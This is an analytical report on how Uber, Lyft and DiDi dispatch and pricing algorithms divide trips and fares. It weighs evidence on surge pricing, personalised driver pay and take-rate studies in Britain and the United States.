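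Uber's engineers explain how pickup time affects learning. The driver collects the reward at the pickup, and the software discounts it for the time taken to get there. Suppose the discount is 1 per cent a minute and the reward is the fare. Leaving aside the value of the destination, an extra minute then takes about 10 cents off a $10 trip and 50 cents off a $50 trip. Uber's live system may not work this way. The engineers write that they put the value function into the "ranking metric" for matching, but they do not spell out the metric's other terms.

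In switchback experiments around the world, the system raised driver earnings by 0.52 per cent and reduced passenger cancellations by 2.2 per cent. A driver who makes $200 a day would get about $1 more. The engineers do not specify whether they measured earnings per hour or in total, and total earnings can rise just because drivers work more.

Uber describes its dispatch goal differently to different readers. On its page for the general public, Uber says it pairs people "with the aim of reducing the average wait time for everyone". Uber's engineers describe the goal as minimising passengers' waits while maximising drivers' earnings. When those two aims conflict, the system can't pursue both without a rule for how much extra waiting is acceptable for a given gain in earnings.

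Uber's *Algorithmic Transparency Report 2025* (2025), which covers Europe, lists factors the software weighs but not the weights it gives them. These include whether a match will reduce overall waiting, avoid unnecessary empty driving, and improve the driver's chance of another job after the drop-off. Uber acknowledges that a driver may not get the closest passenger, because a different match "leads to a better outcome for users as a whole". The software will therefore sometimes make one person worse off to improve the total. According to the report, a Marketplace Fairness Team evaluates fairness at Uber, but the report includes none of the team's findings.

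### Sharing trips with driverless cars

Uber also uses its value function to match and position driverless cars, which it says is aimed at "maximizing fleet productivity". In Austin and Atlanta, these include cars run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Passengers who request an UberX, Uber Comfort or the electric version of either may be offered a Waymo, according to Uber's answers to common questions about the partnership. Those who decline or do not respond get a human driver instead. Only human drivers provide larger cars, shared rides and Uber Premier. Passengers can also improve their chances of getting a Waymo, according to Uber's *Your autonomous ride is arriving now*.

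These rules determine which trips a Waymo can take, but not whether a Waymo or a driver gets the first offer when both are equally close. That choice could matter a great deal to drivers. A driver loses money while waiting for a trip, but when a driverless car sits idle, the loss falls on whoever owns or finances it. If Uber shares that cost, or has promised Waymo a certain amount of work, it has a reason to send the car first. This is an inference from the incentives, not evidence of what Uber does. Driverless cars may also reach the best places sooner, because they go wherever the software sends them, while drivers can refuse.

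A union of Uber and Lyft drivers in Atlanta alleges that Waymo's cars are lowering drivers' pay (Landymore, 2026, *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*). To find out whether dispatch is part of the cause, an outsider would need to know how often Uber offered a trip to a Waymo when a suitable driver was closer.

Uber and Lyft drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to an analysis by the data company Gridwise described in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026). The decline may reflect competition from Waymo or something else that changed over the same period. It isn't evidence about how Uber divides trips, because Waymo's exclusive partnership with Uber covers Austin and Atlanta, not Los Angeles.

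Uber's control over this division could grow or shrink. The company is lobbying in Washington, DC, and New Jersey for a rule requiring "hybrid" networks, in which people and driverless cars work through the same app, according to Popa (2026), in *Uber lobbies to force robotaxis onto its app*. Waymo, however, plans to end its exclusive partnership with Uber in January 2028 and take bookings through its own app in the two cities the partnership covers, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026), which quotes a Bloomberg report. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the present arrangement "a little bit of a crapshoot" for passengers who want a Waymo.

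### Did everyone gain?

| | DiDi | Lyft | Uber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for a trip | Fare, averaged over recent trips from the area | Driver's earnings or trip fare | No unit given |
| How a passenger's wait can count | Distance penalty, chance of completion | Chance of cancellation, perhaps driver's time | Discount on the reward (in learning) |
| Published result for drivers | Total income up 1.3% | No figure | Earnings up 0.52% |
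| Published result for passengers | Completion rate up 0.4% | 13% fewer requests with no driver, 3% fewer cancellations | 2.2% fewer cancellations |

The paper Martin co-wrote describes a gain for all sides as a rare exception, which is a more careful claim than his comment to Kellogg Insight about Lyft's system: "There is literally no downside."

Software that keeps pickups short during a shortage can help passengers, drivers and the platform at the same time, because it reduces driving that benefits nobody. If a pickup takes five minutes and the trip 15, a driver can complete three trips an hour. If the pickup takes 15 minutes, the driver can complete only two. During a shortage, sending drivers on long pickups leaves even fewer of them free, so the next pickups are longer still. Passengers wait longer, drivers earn less, and some drivers go home. Economists call this a wild goose chase.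 Uber cites a study of it by Juan Camilo Castillo, Glen Weyl and Uber's own Dan Knoepfle, and argues that its dispatch and pricing systems help to prevent it.

But some people can lose even when the average rises. If all of Uber's drivers had started with equal earnings, and four in five gained 1.5 per cent while the fifth lost 3.4 per cent, the average gain would still be 0.52 per cent. None of the three companies breaks down its results by driver or by neighbourhood. Uber's results may differ between neighbourhoods. Its engineers write that they nudge matches "away from low-value states", which include places where drivers tend to sit idle after a drop-off. This spares drivers some unpaid time, but it may also make rides to those places harder to get when drivers are scarce, and a citywide cancellation rate would not show whether that happens.

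DiDi published the most detail, and its results are the most mixed. Results in one city, labelled City V, were worse on every measure. In simulations of three cities, the new dispatch system mostly completed a larger share of requests than DiDi's previous learning system at busy times, but a smaller share at the start and end of the day. People who travel or drive at quiet hours may therefore have done better under the previous system.

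Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues also compared DiDi's new system with two alternatives in simulations of City II. Compared with the method that minimised pickup distance, the new system raised the completion rate by 1.64 per cent and driver income by 1.36 per cent. The previous learning system raised the completion rate by 1.39 per cent and driver income by 1.96 per cent. The simulations covered only three days, so the differences may not be reliable. If they are, choosing the new system over the previous one would give passengers in City II a better chance of a completed trip but drivers less income.

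Neither Lyft nor Uber published a comparison like this. Lyft's team spent more than a year refining its system, and Martin recalls a dashboard that showed each measure in green if a new version beat the existing system and in red if it did worse. Lyft launched a version that did better on every measure. Azagirre and colleagues mention an early version that made poor matches in a significant number of cases, but they give no results for it. Results for the versions that improved some measures and worsened others would reveal the most about how Lyft traded one measure against another, because they would show which gains the company turned down and what losses would have come with them.

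## How do pricing algorithms divide a fare?

In Uber's early years, one formula set both what the passenger paid and what the driver earned. According to *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate* (Hall, Horton and Knoepfle, 2023), the app worked much like a taxi meter, with a starting charge plus rates per minute and per mile. It also applied a "surge" multiplier that rose above 1 when requests outnumbered drivers. The driver got the fare minus Uber's commission.

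A typical US trip in the data covered six miles and took 16 minutes. At hypothetical rates of $1 a mile and 25 cents a minute, that trip costs $10 before any starting charge, and a driver who pays 25 per cent commission keeps $7.50. With a surge multiplier of 1.5, the passenger pays $15 and the driver keeps $11.25. However much the software changes the price, the driver's share stays at 75 per cent, so a driver who knows the fare can work out the pay.

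### How the two prices came apart

Around the end of 2016, Uber began quoting passengers a price in advance, based on the expected time and distance. Drivers generally still earned by the minute and the mile, so a traffic jam could raise their pay without raising the passenger's price.

Surge pricing can further loosen the link between what passengers pay and what drivers earn. A multiplier of 1.5 adds $5 to a $10 trip and $20 to a $40 one, which gives drivers in a busy area a reason to refuse short trips and wait for a long one. *Driver Surge Pricing* (2019) finds that a flat bonus gives drivers better incentives. If passengers still pay the multiplier but drivers get 75 per cent of the normal fare plus $8, the platform loses 50 cents on the short trip and keeps $22 on the long one.

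In 2022 Uber began to replace the driver's pay formula as well. *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Dubal, 2023) reports that California's drivers lost the time-and-mileage calculation that autumn and got "upfront fares" instead. The change came to Britain in 2023, according to *The human price of dynamic pay*, Sharp's report for the Trades Union Congress. One London driver told Sharp that he used to put the miles and minutes into a spreadsheet and get his exact pay. Ontario followed on 8 October 2024, as the Rideshare Drivers Association of Ontario (2024) reports in *AI-Driven Pricing and Pay is Bad for Drivers and Customers*.

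Separate pricing has real uses. A trip to a remote suburb may need to pay well, because the driver will probably come back empty, while the passenger may be unwilling to cover that cost. With two prices, the platform can make up the difference from other trips. An Uber spokesperson gave a similar reason in Computer Weekly's *Uber CEO denies pricing algorithm uses ‘behavioural patterns’*: the system makes rides more reliable, which creates more trips for drivers. It also lets the platform widen its own share without announcing a new commission. (The advocacy group behind NELP's *Unpacking Uber & Lyft's Take Rates* (2025) puts Uber's share at 42 per cent, up from 32 before the switch.)

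### Which trip should the driver get?

Once drivers' pay no longer follows the fare, it matters a great deal whether the dispatch software is set to maximise pay or fares. Suppose one driver is free and two passengers want rides of the same length.

| | Trip X | Trip Y | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger pays | $40 | $30 | X |
| Driver gets, separate pricing | $18 | $24 | Y |
| Platform keeps, separate pricing | $22 | $6 | X |
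| Driver gets, 25% commission | $30 | $22.50 | X |
| Platform keeps, 25% commission | $10 | $7.50 | X |

Under the fixed commission, the software sends the driver to Trip X whether it maximises fares, driver pay or the platform's margin. Under separate pricing, it still chooses X if it maximises fares or margin, but chooses Y if it maximises driver pay. That choice determines whether the driver gets the $6 and which passenger has to wait. Lyft has described its reward both as driver earnings and as the trip fare, which could lead to different choices here.

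Giving driver pay a modest weight would not change which trip scores higher. If the score is the platform's margin plus *t* times the driver's pay, X scores 22 + 18*t* and Y scores 6 + 24*t*. Y wins only when *t* is above 2.67, meaning that a dollar for the driver counts more than 2.67 times as much as a dollar for the company. The pricing software has already determined most of the split between driver and company before dispatch chooses between these trips.

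### Putting the weight in the price

A weight on driver pay can do more if the pricing software uses it too. Take an invented platform that chooses a price *p* and a driver's pay *w* for one kind of trip. The chance that a passenger books is 1 − *p*/40, so nobody books at $40. The chance that a driver accepts is *w*/30, so every driver accepts at $30. The software maximises:

$$\Big(1-\frac{p}{40}\Big)\times\frac{w}{30}\times\big(p-w+t\,w\big)$$

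The last bracket is the platform's margin plus *t* times the driver's pay. At *t* = 0 the software counts only the margin, and at *t* = 0.25 it counts a dollar of driver pay as 25 cents of margin.

For any given price, the score is highest when pay is *p* / 2(1 − *t*). Substituting this into the formula gives a score proportional to (1 − *p*/40)*p*², which peaks at a price of $26.67 whatever the value of *t*. At that price, 33 of every 100 people who ask for a quote will book.

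| Weight on driver pay (*t*) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger's price | $26.67 | $26.67 | $26.67 |
| Driver's pay | $13.33 | $17.78 | $26.67 |
| Take rate | 50% | 33% | 0% |
| Completed trips per 100 quotes | 14.8 | 19.8 | 29.6 |
| Platform's margin per 100 quotes | $198 | $176 | $0 |
| Total driver pay per 100 quotes | $198 | $351 | $790 |

Raising the weight from 0 to 0.25 costs the platform 11 per cent of its margin, or $22 per 100 quotes. Drivers collect $154 more, though they also drive more, and a third more trips go ahead. Raising the weight again, to 0.5, eliminates the margin. The first increase costs little because a platform that maximises its margin starts at the top of a curve, where the curve is nearly flat. A real platform might therefore be able to raise pay somewhat without much harm to itself, but nobody can say how much without knowing its actual curves.

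The price stays constant only because of the curves in this example. If no driver would accept less than $5, and acceptance rose evenly from there to $30, the price would fall from $28.33 to $27.92 as *t* went from 0 to 0.25, and passengers would share a little of the gain. Other curves would raise the price.

### The economists' case for surge

If a platform is short of drivers, raising the price can increase the number of people who get a ride. A higher price can prevent the "wild goose chase", a spiral of ever longer pickups that Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl analysed.

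Suppose a town has 60 drivers and every trip lasts 15 minutes. When fewer cars are free, the nearest one is usually further away, so we can model the pickup time as 20 minutes divided by the square root of the number of free cars. With 16 free cars, a pickup takes five minutes, and the 44 busy drivers complete 132 trips an hour. If demand surges until only one car is free, a pickup takes 20 minutes, and the 59 busy drivers complete 101 trips an hour. Nearly a quarter fewer passengers travel, even though almost every driver is working. A price that discourages enough requests to keep 16 cars free would give passengers as a group more rides and drivers more paid trips.

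Surge can also bring out more drivers. *Spatio-Temporal Pricing for Ridesharing Platforms* (2018) cites evidence that it did so in several US cities in 2014 and 2015. It also reports that when Uber's surge system failed in New York on New Year's Eve 2014, waits grew much longer and a much smaller share of requests ended in a ride. According to Uber's *Algorithmic Transparency Report* (2026) for the United States, thousands of passengers were stranded in Las Vegas when emergency rules banned surge in 2020, and the governor had to create an exemption. The New York failure is better evidence of surge's effect because the pandemic disrupted travel in Las Vegas in other ways too.

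According to *Spatio-Temporal Pricing*, the chase happens because the platform always sends a driver as soon as anyone asks. A platform could also prevent it without surge, by refusing very long pickups or making passengers queue. Surge gives the scarce cars to passengers who will pay more, a distance limit to those who happen to be near a free driver, and a queue to those who can wait.

Surge pricing may help overall without benefiting drivers. Castillo (2025), in *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, used Uber data to model replacing surge with a uniform price chosen by Uber. For every $100 that passengers spend, surge makes passengers $3.57 better off than the uniform price would, drivers $0.98 worse off and the platform $0.50 worse off in current profits. Passengers at every income level gain. Drivers who work long hours lose the most, especially women.

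A plausible reason that drivers lose from surge pricing, even though it raises their pay at busy times, is that Uber would set a uniform price higher than the price it now charges at quiet times. Someone who drives only on Saturday nights benefits from surge, but someone who drives all week also works the quiet hours, when fares are lower.

These figures are estimates from a model. An earlier draft, Castillo (2020), put the passengers' gain at $5.25 and the total gain at $1.59, compared with a total of $2.15 in the final version. The direction of the estimated effects is more reliable than their size. That direction also conflicts with the more optimistic view in Olin Business School's *Research finds Uber’s surge pricing benefits customers and drivers* (2017), which describes theoretical work in which everyone can gain.

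### Do more drivers cancel a pay rise?

Hall and colleagues raise a more awkward problem for anyone who wants to put a weight on driver pay. They followed 36 US cities from June 2014 to January 2017, while Uber repeatedly changed its base fares. Drivers' pay rose and fell with the fare. These were the effects of a 10 per cent rise:

| | Effect of a 10% higher base fare |
|---|---|
| Drivers' hourly earnings, first week | about +6% |
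| Drivers' hourly earnings, average over the study | +0.7% (possibly zero) |
| Share of logged-in time with a passenger in the car | −7% |
| Passengers' waiting time | −6% |
| Total hours of passenger travel | −2.5% |

When fares rose, drivers earned more per trip, so they worked more hours and more people drove. Passengers travelled less because prices were higher. Each driver therefore spent more time waiting, and after about eight weeks hourly earnings were close to their original level. The same process ran in reverse after fare cuts.

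Hall and colleagues still conclude that fare rises probably made drivers better off, because drivers chose to work more. An idle hour also costs drivers less than a busy one, since they drive more slowly or stop when they have no passenger. Hall and Knoepfle were Uber employees and shareholders, which is a reason for caution, although the research contract barred any party from reviewing the manuscript beforehand.

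The result does not carry over directly to the invented platform above, where demand does not fall because drivers are paid more without passengers being charged more. But new drivers would still reduce each driver's hourly gain. Suppose a driver completes two trips an hour at $13.33 each and earns $26.67. If pay rises to $17.78 a trip, hourly earnings return to $26.67 once extra drivers have cut the rate to one and a half trips an hour. Total driver pay in the example rises by 78 per cent, so total hours could also rise by 78 per cent before the hourly gain disappeared. Drivers would still get the money, but much of it would go to people who were not driving before, and passengers would get shorter waits.

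A weight on pay per trip could therefore improve the software's measure of driver pay while barely changing hourly earnings. To raise hourly earnings, the weight would have to apply to earnings per logged-in hour, including standby time, and the platform might also have to limit how many drivers can log in. *Minimum Earnings Regulation and the Stability of Marketplaces* reaches a similar conclusion about minimum-pay rules. In its model, platforms that let anyone drive at any time can raise earnings only a little, and even that causes much more idle time.

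Testing such a weight would be difficult too. A switchback experiment that alternates every few hours would measure most of the early gain in hourly pay but miss the drivers who arrive over the next two months, so it would exaggerate the long-run benefit. It would likewise exaggerate the long-run harm from a pay cut. If the entry argument is right, hourly pay recovers after a cut because some people drive less or quit, but a driver with a car loan and no other job may not be able to do either.

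### Dubal's argument about personal pay

Economists such as Hall study the average driver. Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, asks why two drivers can be paid different amounts for similar work, a practice she calls algorithmic wage discrimination.

Few people dispute that platforms divide fares with more information than drivers have. Platforms record where drivers go, how long they work and how they respond to incentives, while drivers can only guess how the software calculates their pay.

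Dubal then argues that these data let a company pay each worker just enough to get the behaviour it wants, "perhaps" as little as the worker will accept. She compares this to price discrimination, where a seller charges each customer as much as that customer will pay. With the word "perhaps", she moves from what a platform could do to what it may be doing.

The invented platform's acceptance curve implies that drivers' minimum acceptable pay is spread evenly between $0 and $30. With no weight on driver pay, the platform offers everyone $13.33. If it knew each driver's minimum and offered exactly that amount whenever it was below the price, the best price would still be $26.67 and average pay per completed trip would still be $13.33, but the number of trips would double. Each driver who accepted would get only their minimum. A driver who would accept $5 would get $5 instead of $13.33, and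 a driver whose minimum is $20, who previously refused every offer, would get $20. The platform's margin would double to $395 per 100 quotes.

The change would therefore not show up in average pay. Passengers would also gain, because more of their requests would succeed, so even extreme personalisation can make a market economically more efficient. Drivers who suspected that their offers were personalised would have a reason to refuse some acceptable ones, to give the impression that they require higher pay.

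Dubal's evidence that pay differs between people comes from more than eight years of research among Uber and Lyft drivers, mostly in the San Francisco Bay Area. Drivers told her that colleagues in the same area saw different surge bonuses. Some got "quests", which pay a bonus for completing a set number of rides, while others got a smaller quest or none. One driver had finished 95 of the 96 rides he needed for $100 and then waited 45 minutes in a busy area for the last one. He suspected the software was holding it back, but said he could not verify this. Drivers who had worked for over six months raised this kind of suspicion 28 times in her interviews and notes from 2020 to 2022.

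Dubal's work with drivers is good evidence of how they experience the system and of differences in their bonuses, but weaker evidence of why a particular offer was low. The drivers were organising against the companies, and people are more likely to remember a long wait when $100 depends on it.

Her moral premise, which needs less proof, is that minimum-wage and equal-pay laws reflect a shared belief that work should bring a predictable income and similar pay for similar work. She argues that pay that changes from hour to hour and person to person violates that belief even where it is legal. Sharp makes the same point about Britain, arguing that variable pay shifts risk onto workers whether or not anyone designed it to.

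A formula can also produce unequal pay without using any personal data. Dubal discusses a study, co-written by Hall, that found that male Uber drivers earned more per hour than female drivers. Hall and his co-authors attribute the gap to faster driving, more experience with the app, and where and when people drove. Dubal replies that Uber chose a pay structure that rewards those things.

Dubal doubts that disclosure would solve the problem, because the software keeps changing and workers would still lack the power to object. She proposes a ban that workers could not waive. One version would let platforms set pay using only distance, driving time, location and time of day, on top of an hourly minimum that covers all the hours people work. Workers could then check their pay again. But the list omits live demand, so a strict reading would also end surge pay for drivers, which is one way to relieve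 a shortage. Dubal leaves the details open, including whether platforms could still offer bonuses on the same terms to everyone.

### What the platforms reply

In a 2021 letter that Dubal quotes, Uber called the suggestion that it varies prices by profiling users "completely unfounded and factually incorrect". Dubal replies that outsiders cannot judge whether that is true.

The dispute resumed in February 2024, when Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told an investor who had asked about upfront fares that Uber could do better at "targeting different trips to different drivers". Novara Media's *Uber Boss Makes Shocking Admission Over ‘Algorithmic Wage Discrimination’* presented the remark as an admission. Uber told Computer Weekly that he was referring to drivers' preferences, not to individual prices based on their data.

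Both sides could be right, because they use different definitions. Dubal's definition covers who gets which job as well as the pay for each job, and it includes differences caused by location, supply and demand. It therefore covers ordinary surge pricing and sending better trips to some drivers. Uber denies the narrower practice of using a driver's personal data to set that driver's price.

Uber's other main reply is that drivers are free to refuse. It says they usually see the pay and destination first, can decline without penalty, and often run a rival's app at the same time. The risk of losing drivers to a rival does limit how low a platform can set pay, especially where several platforms compete. But each refusal means more unpaid time for the driver, and a record of refusals is the information a platform would need to estimate the lowest pay that driver will accept.

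David Weil was the lead expert witness for Massachusetts in its case against Uber and Lyft. In *The Dangerous Myth of Flexibility* (2026), he accepts that people like to control when they work, but argues that the companies use this to justify a model that mainly benefits themselves.

### By trip or by person?

Uber openly describes varying pay by trip, so that practice is well documented. Pay that varies by person takes several forms, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

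| What varies | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay, by route, time and demand | Uber's own descriptions | Documented |
| Bonuses, by driver | Drivers' accounts; Uber refers to "tailored promotions" | Documented |
| Which trips a driver sees | Khosrowshahi's remark and Uber's explanation of it | Documented as an aim |
| Pay offered to two drivers for the same trip | Drivers' side-by-side tests | Observed, cause unknown |
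| Base pay set by a driver's predicted minimum | Indirect statistical evidence | Alleged, and Uber denies it |

Michigan Public (2023) reported that two brothers sat in the same room with their Uber apps open and saw nearly identical jobs, but the app offered one brother slightly more. They could only guess why. Other drivers have put their phones on one table and seen different pay for the same ride on both Uber and Lyft, according to San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers Protest Uber's Black Box Fare System*. Profiling could explain these differences, but so could a bonus that only one driver had earned, a change in demand between two offers, or a random experiment. Uber says it runs A/B tests, which show different users different versions of a feature.

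Kala (2026), in *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, compared many drivers' pay before and after Uber's 2022 switch, which reached different places at different times. Kala found that average earnings per trip fell and pay became more personalised, while drivers were better matched to trips. This is stronger evidence than comparing two phones, but it still infers the software's behaviour from its results.

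Uber's published principles state that it does not use personal data to personalise passengers' prices, though it may personalise discounts. This is contested, as Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (2026) found that people saw very different prices for identical trips. A footnote limits the principles to Uber's consumer products in the United States, so they do not cover driver pay. The lack of a similar promise to drivers does not show that Uber personalises their base pay.

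When Uber was testing upfront fares in 2022, Amos Toh of Human Rights Watch told The Markup that his organisation had no evidence of the company basing pay on what a driver would accept for a ride. He said the real problem was that secrecy made this impossible to check. To check it, an outsider would need to see what Uber offered different drivers for the same trip at the same moment, including the offers they refused, along with each driver's record of accepting low pay.

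## What have outside studies found about fares and driver pay?

Researchers can't see the offers Uber makes to its drivers, so they work with what drivers and passengers can collect, such as data files, receipts and screenshots. One of the largest collections comes from Britain, where people have a legal right to a copy of the data a company holds on them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, requested this data for 258 Uber drivers. A typical reply contained 40 to 45 files, with no trip number to link fares to payments, so Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford matched the two by timestamp. The files cover more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

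### Hourly pay in Britain

Uber introduced separate pricing, which Binns and colleagues call dynamic pricing, in London in February 2023 and across the UK by that summer. The researchers compared average pay in the year before and the year after. They adjusted the figures for inflation but did not subtract drivers' costs, such as fuel and insurance.

| Hours counted | Year before | Year after | Change |
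|---|---|---|---|
| All logged-in time | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Trips and the drive to the pickup | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Most of the fall seems to have come from extra waiting. Judging by the two rows, drivers spent about 60 per cent of their logged-in time on jobs before the change and 53 per cent after it, counting the drive to the pickup. If that share had stayed the same, pay per logged-in hour would have fallen by about 66 pence instead of £3.14.

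Separate pricing may have caused some of the extra waiting, for example if higher fares put passengers off. But drivers who helped to design the study blamed the recruitment of more drivers, and one mentioned 10,000 new drivers on the road. Binns and colleagues say they can't isolate the effect of the new pricing on pay or waiting, because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers may have changed too. The University of Oxford is less careful in its press release, *New Oxford research reveals Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse off* (2025), where it says dynamic pricing "has led to" lower earnings.

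The size of the fall in pay also depends on the baseline. The researchers describe real hourly pay as roughly stagnant since 2016. The year before the change may have been unusually good for drivers, because passengers were returning after the pandemic. The researchers also adjusted pay using the Retail Prices Index, which usually runs above Britain's main measure of inflation and so makes the fall look larger.

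Binns and colleagues followed 114 drivers who worked throughout the two years. After the change, 93 of them earned less per hour and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts beforehand, and the researchers found no clear difference in their hours or experience. Those whose pay rose tended to accept slightly more of the jobs they were offered. Average pay for all 114 fell by £1.45, from £18.52 to £17.07. The researchers call this a larger drop than the one across all drivers, but that drop was £3.14. They may have adjusted only one of the two comparisons for inflation.

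The 258 drivers are a tiny part of Uber's UK workforce of about 100,000. They chose to join a scheme run by a campaigning organisation, and drivers with a grievance were probably more likely to sign up. The sample was broadly similar in age and sex to Uber drivers in an earlier study, but that doesn't rule out a difference in pay.

Uber said it did "not recognise the figures" in the University of Oxford study, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025). It said UK drivers took home more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, up on the year before. The study's figures and Uber's total could both be correct if more people were driving.

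The study's claim about predictability is weaker. Binns and colleagues trained models to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 details, such as distance and time of day. A model trained on trips from 2022 failed badly on trips from 2023, and the researchers conclude that drivers' knowledge of the old system may no longer help them. But models they trained on 2017 and 2019 trips explain about 83 per cent of the variation in 2024 pay, compared with 89 per cent for a model trained on 2023 trips. The 2022 model may therefore have failed more because of changes in Uber's data files, which altered the meaning of at least one field that year.

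### How 25 and 29 per cent can both be right

Before separate pricing, Uber kept a fixed 25 per cent of each British fare. Afterwards its mean take rate was still 25 per cent, as Uber had said, but the median rose to 29 per cent. The university's press release gives the 29 per cent figure without calling it a median, so readers could easily mistake it for the average.

Five invented trips show how this can happen:

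| | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 | Trip 4 | Trip 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger pays | £10 | £10 | £10 | £20 | £50 |
| Take rate | −5% | 25% | 29% | 36% | 40% |
| Platform keeps | −£0.50 | £2.50 | £2.90 | £7.20 | £20.00 |

The mean take rate is 25 per cent and the median is 29 per cent. But the platform keeps £32.10 of the £100 that passengers spend, because it takes its largest percentages from the largest fares. With a fixed 25 per cent commission, it would have kept £25.

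Binns and colleagues found the same pattern in real trips. As fares rose, Uber took a larger share and drivers earned less per minute. Uber took more than half of some fares, while on other trips the driver got more than the passenger paid. Uber's revenue after driver pay rose 38 per cent, from £8.47 to £11.70 for each hour drivers spent on jobs, even though the mean take rate had not changed.

That increase probably overstates the effect of separate pricing. Uber changed what its files recorded in February 2022, so the researchers have no take rates for the last year before the new system. The £8.47 is an average for January 2020 to February 2022, a period that includes the pandemic lockdowns and, according to the paper, a year when the commission was only 20 per cent. The paper also doesn't say whether these amounts are adjusted for inflation. If they aren't, the real increase is nearer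 15 per cent, because UK consumer prices rose by about a fifth between the two periods.

TaxiPoint also reports an estimate by Worker Info Exchange that UK drivers lost $1.6 billion in the year to March 2025. The organisation assumed that Uber's cut had risen from 20 to 30 per cent, as it had globally. The mean take rate in the Oxford data did not rise like that.

Around the end of 2024, Uber began showing UK drivers their average take rate each week. The app does not give the figure for each trip, and Uber calculates it differently from Binns and colleagues, deducting passenger promotions and third-party fees from its share. If a £20 trip has a £4 discount and the driver gets £14, the take rate is 30 per cent based on the full price and 12.5 per cent based on the £16 the passenger paid. The researchers use the full price because they regard it as Uber's real valuation of the trip. Their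 method overstates what Uber keeps on discounted trips.

### Take rates in the United States

American estimates vary far more and don't all point in the same direction. *FairFare* (Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lets drivers donate their Uber records through a payroll-data service. A Colorado union recruited 45 drivers, whose records included 76,625 usable trips since 2017. Uber's take rate averaged 30 per cent. It peaked at about 44 per cent around 2021 and 2022, then fell to about 24 per cent in 2024.

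Before seeing their own figures, drivers guessed that Uber took 55 per cent, but the true average for those who answered was 33. Calacci and colleagues report that average take rates were less useful to the union than extreme cases, such as trips where Uber took 80 per cent or more. One of the researchers works part-time for the union and another drives for Uber, so their willingness to publish an inconvenient result makes it more credible.

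Calacci and colleagues also removed every trip with a negative take rate, which raises their average, whereas the Oxford team kept these trips. Earlier figures from the same project should carry less weight. More Perfect Union, a news organisation, reported that Uber's most common take rate was 53 per cent on surge trips and 46 per cent on others, but in the published paper these figures are about 39 and 27 per cent.

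Len Sherman, an adjunct professor at Columbia Business School, reached a very different result in June 2026. He studied about 50,000 trips by three drivers in Dallas, Miami and Tampa, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*. *Your next performance management system might work like Uber* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Uber's take rate was about 15 per cent in the early years, 35 to 40 per cent in 2019 and over 50 per cent in 2025 and 2026. Fares kept rising after Uber introduced upfront pricing in 2022, while the drivers' pay stagnated.

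Three drivers are too few to represent a country, but each had worked in the same city for at least five years, mostly on UberX and mid-priced trips, according to Jalopnik's *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation* (2026). This makes a change of market or type of service a less likely explanation for the trend. Uber replied that Sherman was using "a few individual stories" to make sweeping claims. It said its take rate was about 21 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, after insurance and third-party costs, and that median US driver earnings were over $30 an hour with tips. The hourly figure excludes standby time.

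In spring 2026, Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, had volunteers in Portland, Oregon, take rides with drivers from a union's pool and compared the passengers' receipts with the drivers'. Uber and Lyft kept between 43 and 49.5 per cent of the fares. Uber objected that the drivers were waiting near the passengers, so pickups were unusually short. A separate analysis for Consumer Reports by Princeton researchers found similar shares in Oregon trip data.

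| Study | Where and when | Platform's share |
|---|---|---|
| Calacci and colleagues | Colorado, 2017–2024 | 30% on average, 24% in 2024 |
| Sherman | Dallas, Miami and Tampa, 2025–2026 | Over 50% |
| Consumer Reports, test rides | Portland, 2026 | 43–49.5% |
| Princeton analysis for Consumer Reports | Oregon | Uber 44%, Lyft 52% |

These differences could come from local rules, the mix of trips or which drivers were studied, so the table can't show whether Uber's share rose across the country after 2024.

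### Does insurance belong in the take rate?

Uber told Consumer Reports that its US take rate is around 20 per cent, and Lyft said its own was "significantly lower than 30%". Both companies object to counting what they spend on driver insurance as part of their share. Across six of the Portland test rides, all with the driver Mohamed Drissi, Drissi received $66.73, Uber kept $58.41 and $16.66 went to city and airport fees.

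| Way of calculating Uber's take rate | Result |
|---|---|
| Leave out government fees, count insurance as Uber's | 47% |
| Include government fees in the total, count insurance as Uber's | 41% |
| Include government fees in the total, deduct 21% of it for insurance | 20% |

The 21 per cent is Gridwise's estimate for a typical Uber or Lyft fare, as reported in Benzinga's *Uber's Insurance Charges Varied by Ride Despite the Same Route and Driver*. Gridwise collects drivers' data. The actual amount for Drissi's trips may differ.

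Uber has to pay for insurance, so it doesn't keep the full 47 per cent as profit. But Sherman and other experts told Consumer Reports that insurance is an ordinary cost of doing business and belongs in the take rate. They are right if the aim is to measure how much of a passenger's money reaches the driver. Uber's figure is more useful for measuring what Uber has left after insurance, but a fair comparison would then also deduct the costs of fuel and the car from the driver's share.

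Pay stubs can leave a large part of the fare unexplained. NELP describes one on which Uber listed 17 per cent of what passengers paid as its own take and 45 per cent as the driver's. Uber put the remaining 38 per cent under headings such as taxes and operating costs. The driver therefore did not receive 55 per cent of what passengers paid, although Uber's take rate was 17 per cent by its own method.

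Sherman compared Uber's charge for "estimated commercial auto insurance and operational expenses" across about 100 near-identical trips of about 60 miles between Ithaca, New York, and Syracuse airport. The charge ranged from $13.75 to $50, even though the same driver, who was not among the three in his main study, made every trip in the same Tesla. Benzinga reports 120 trips and says they were pre-booked rides over two years.

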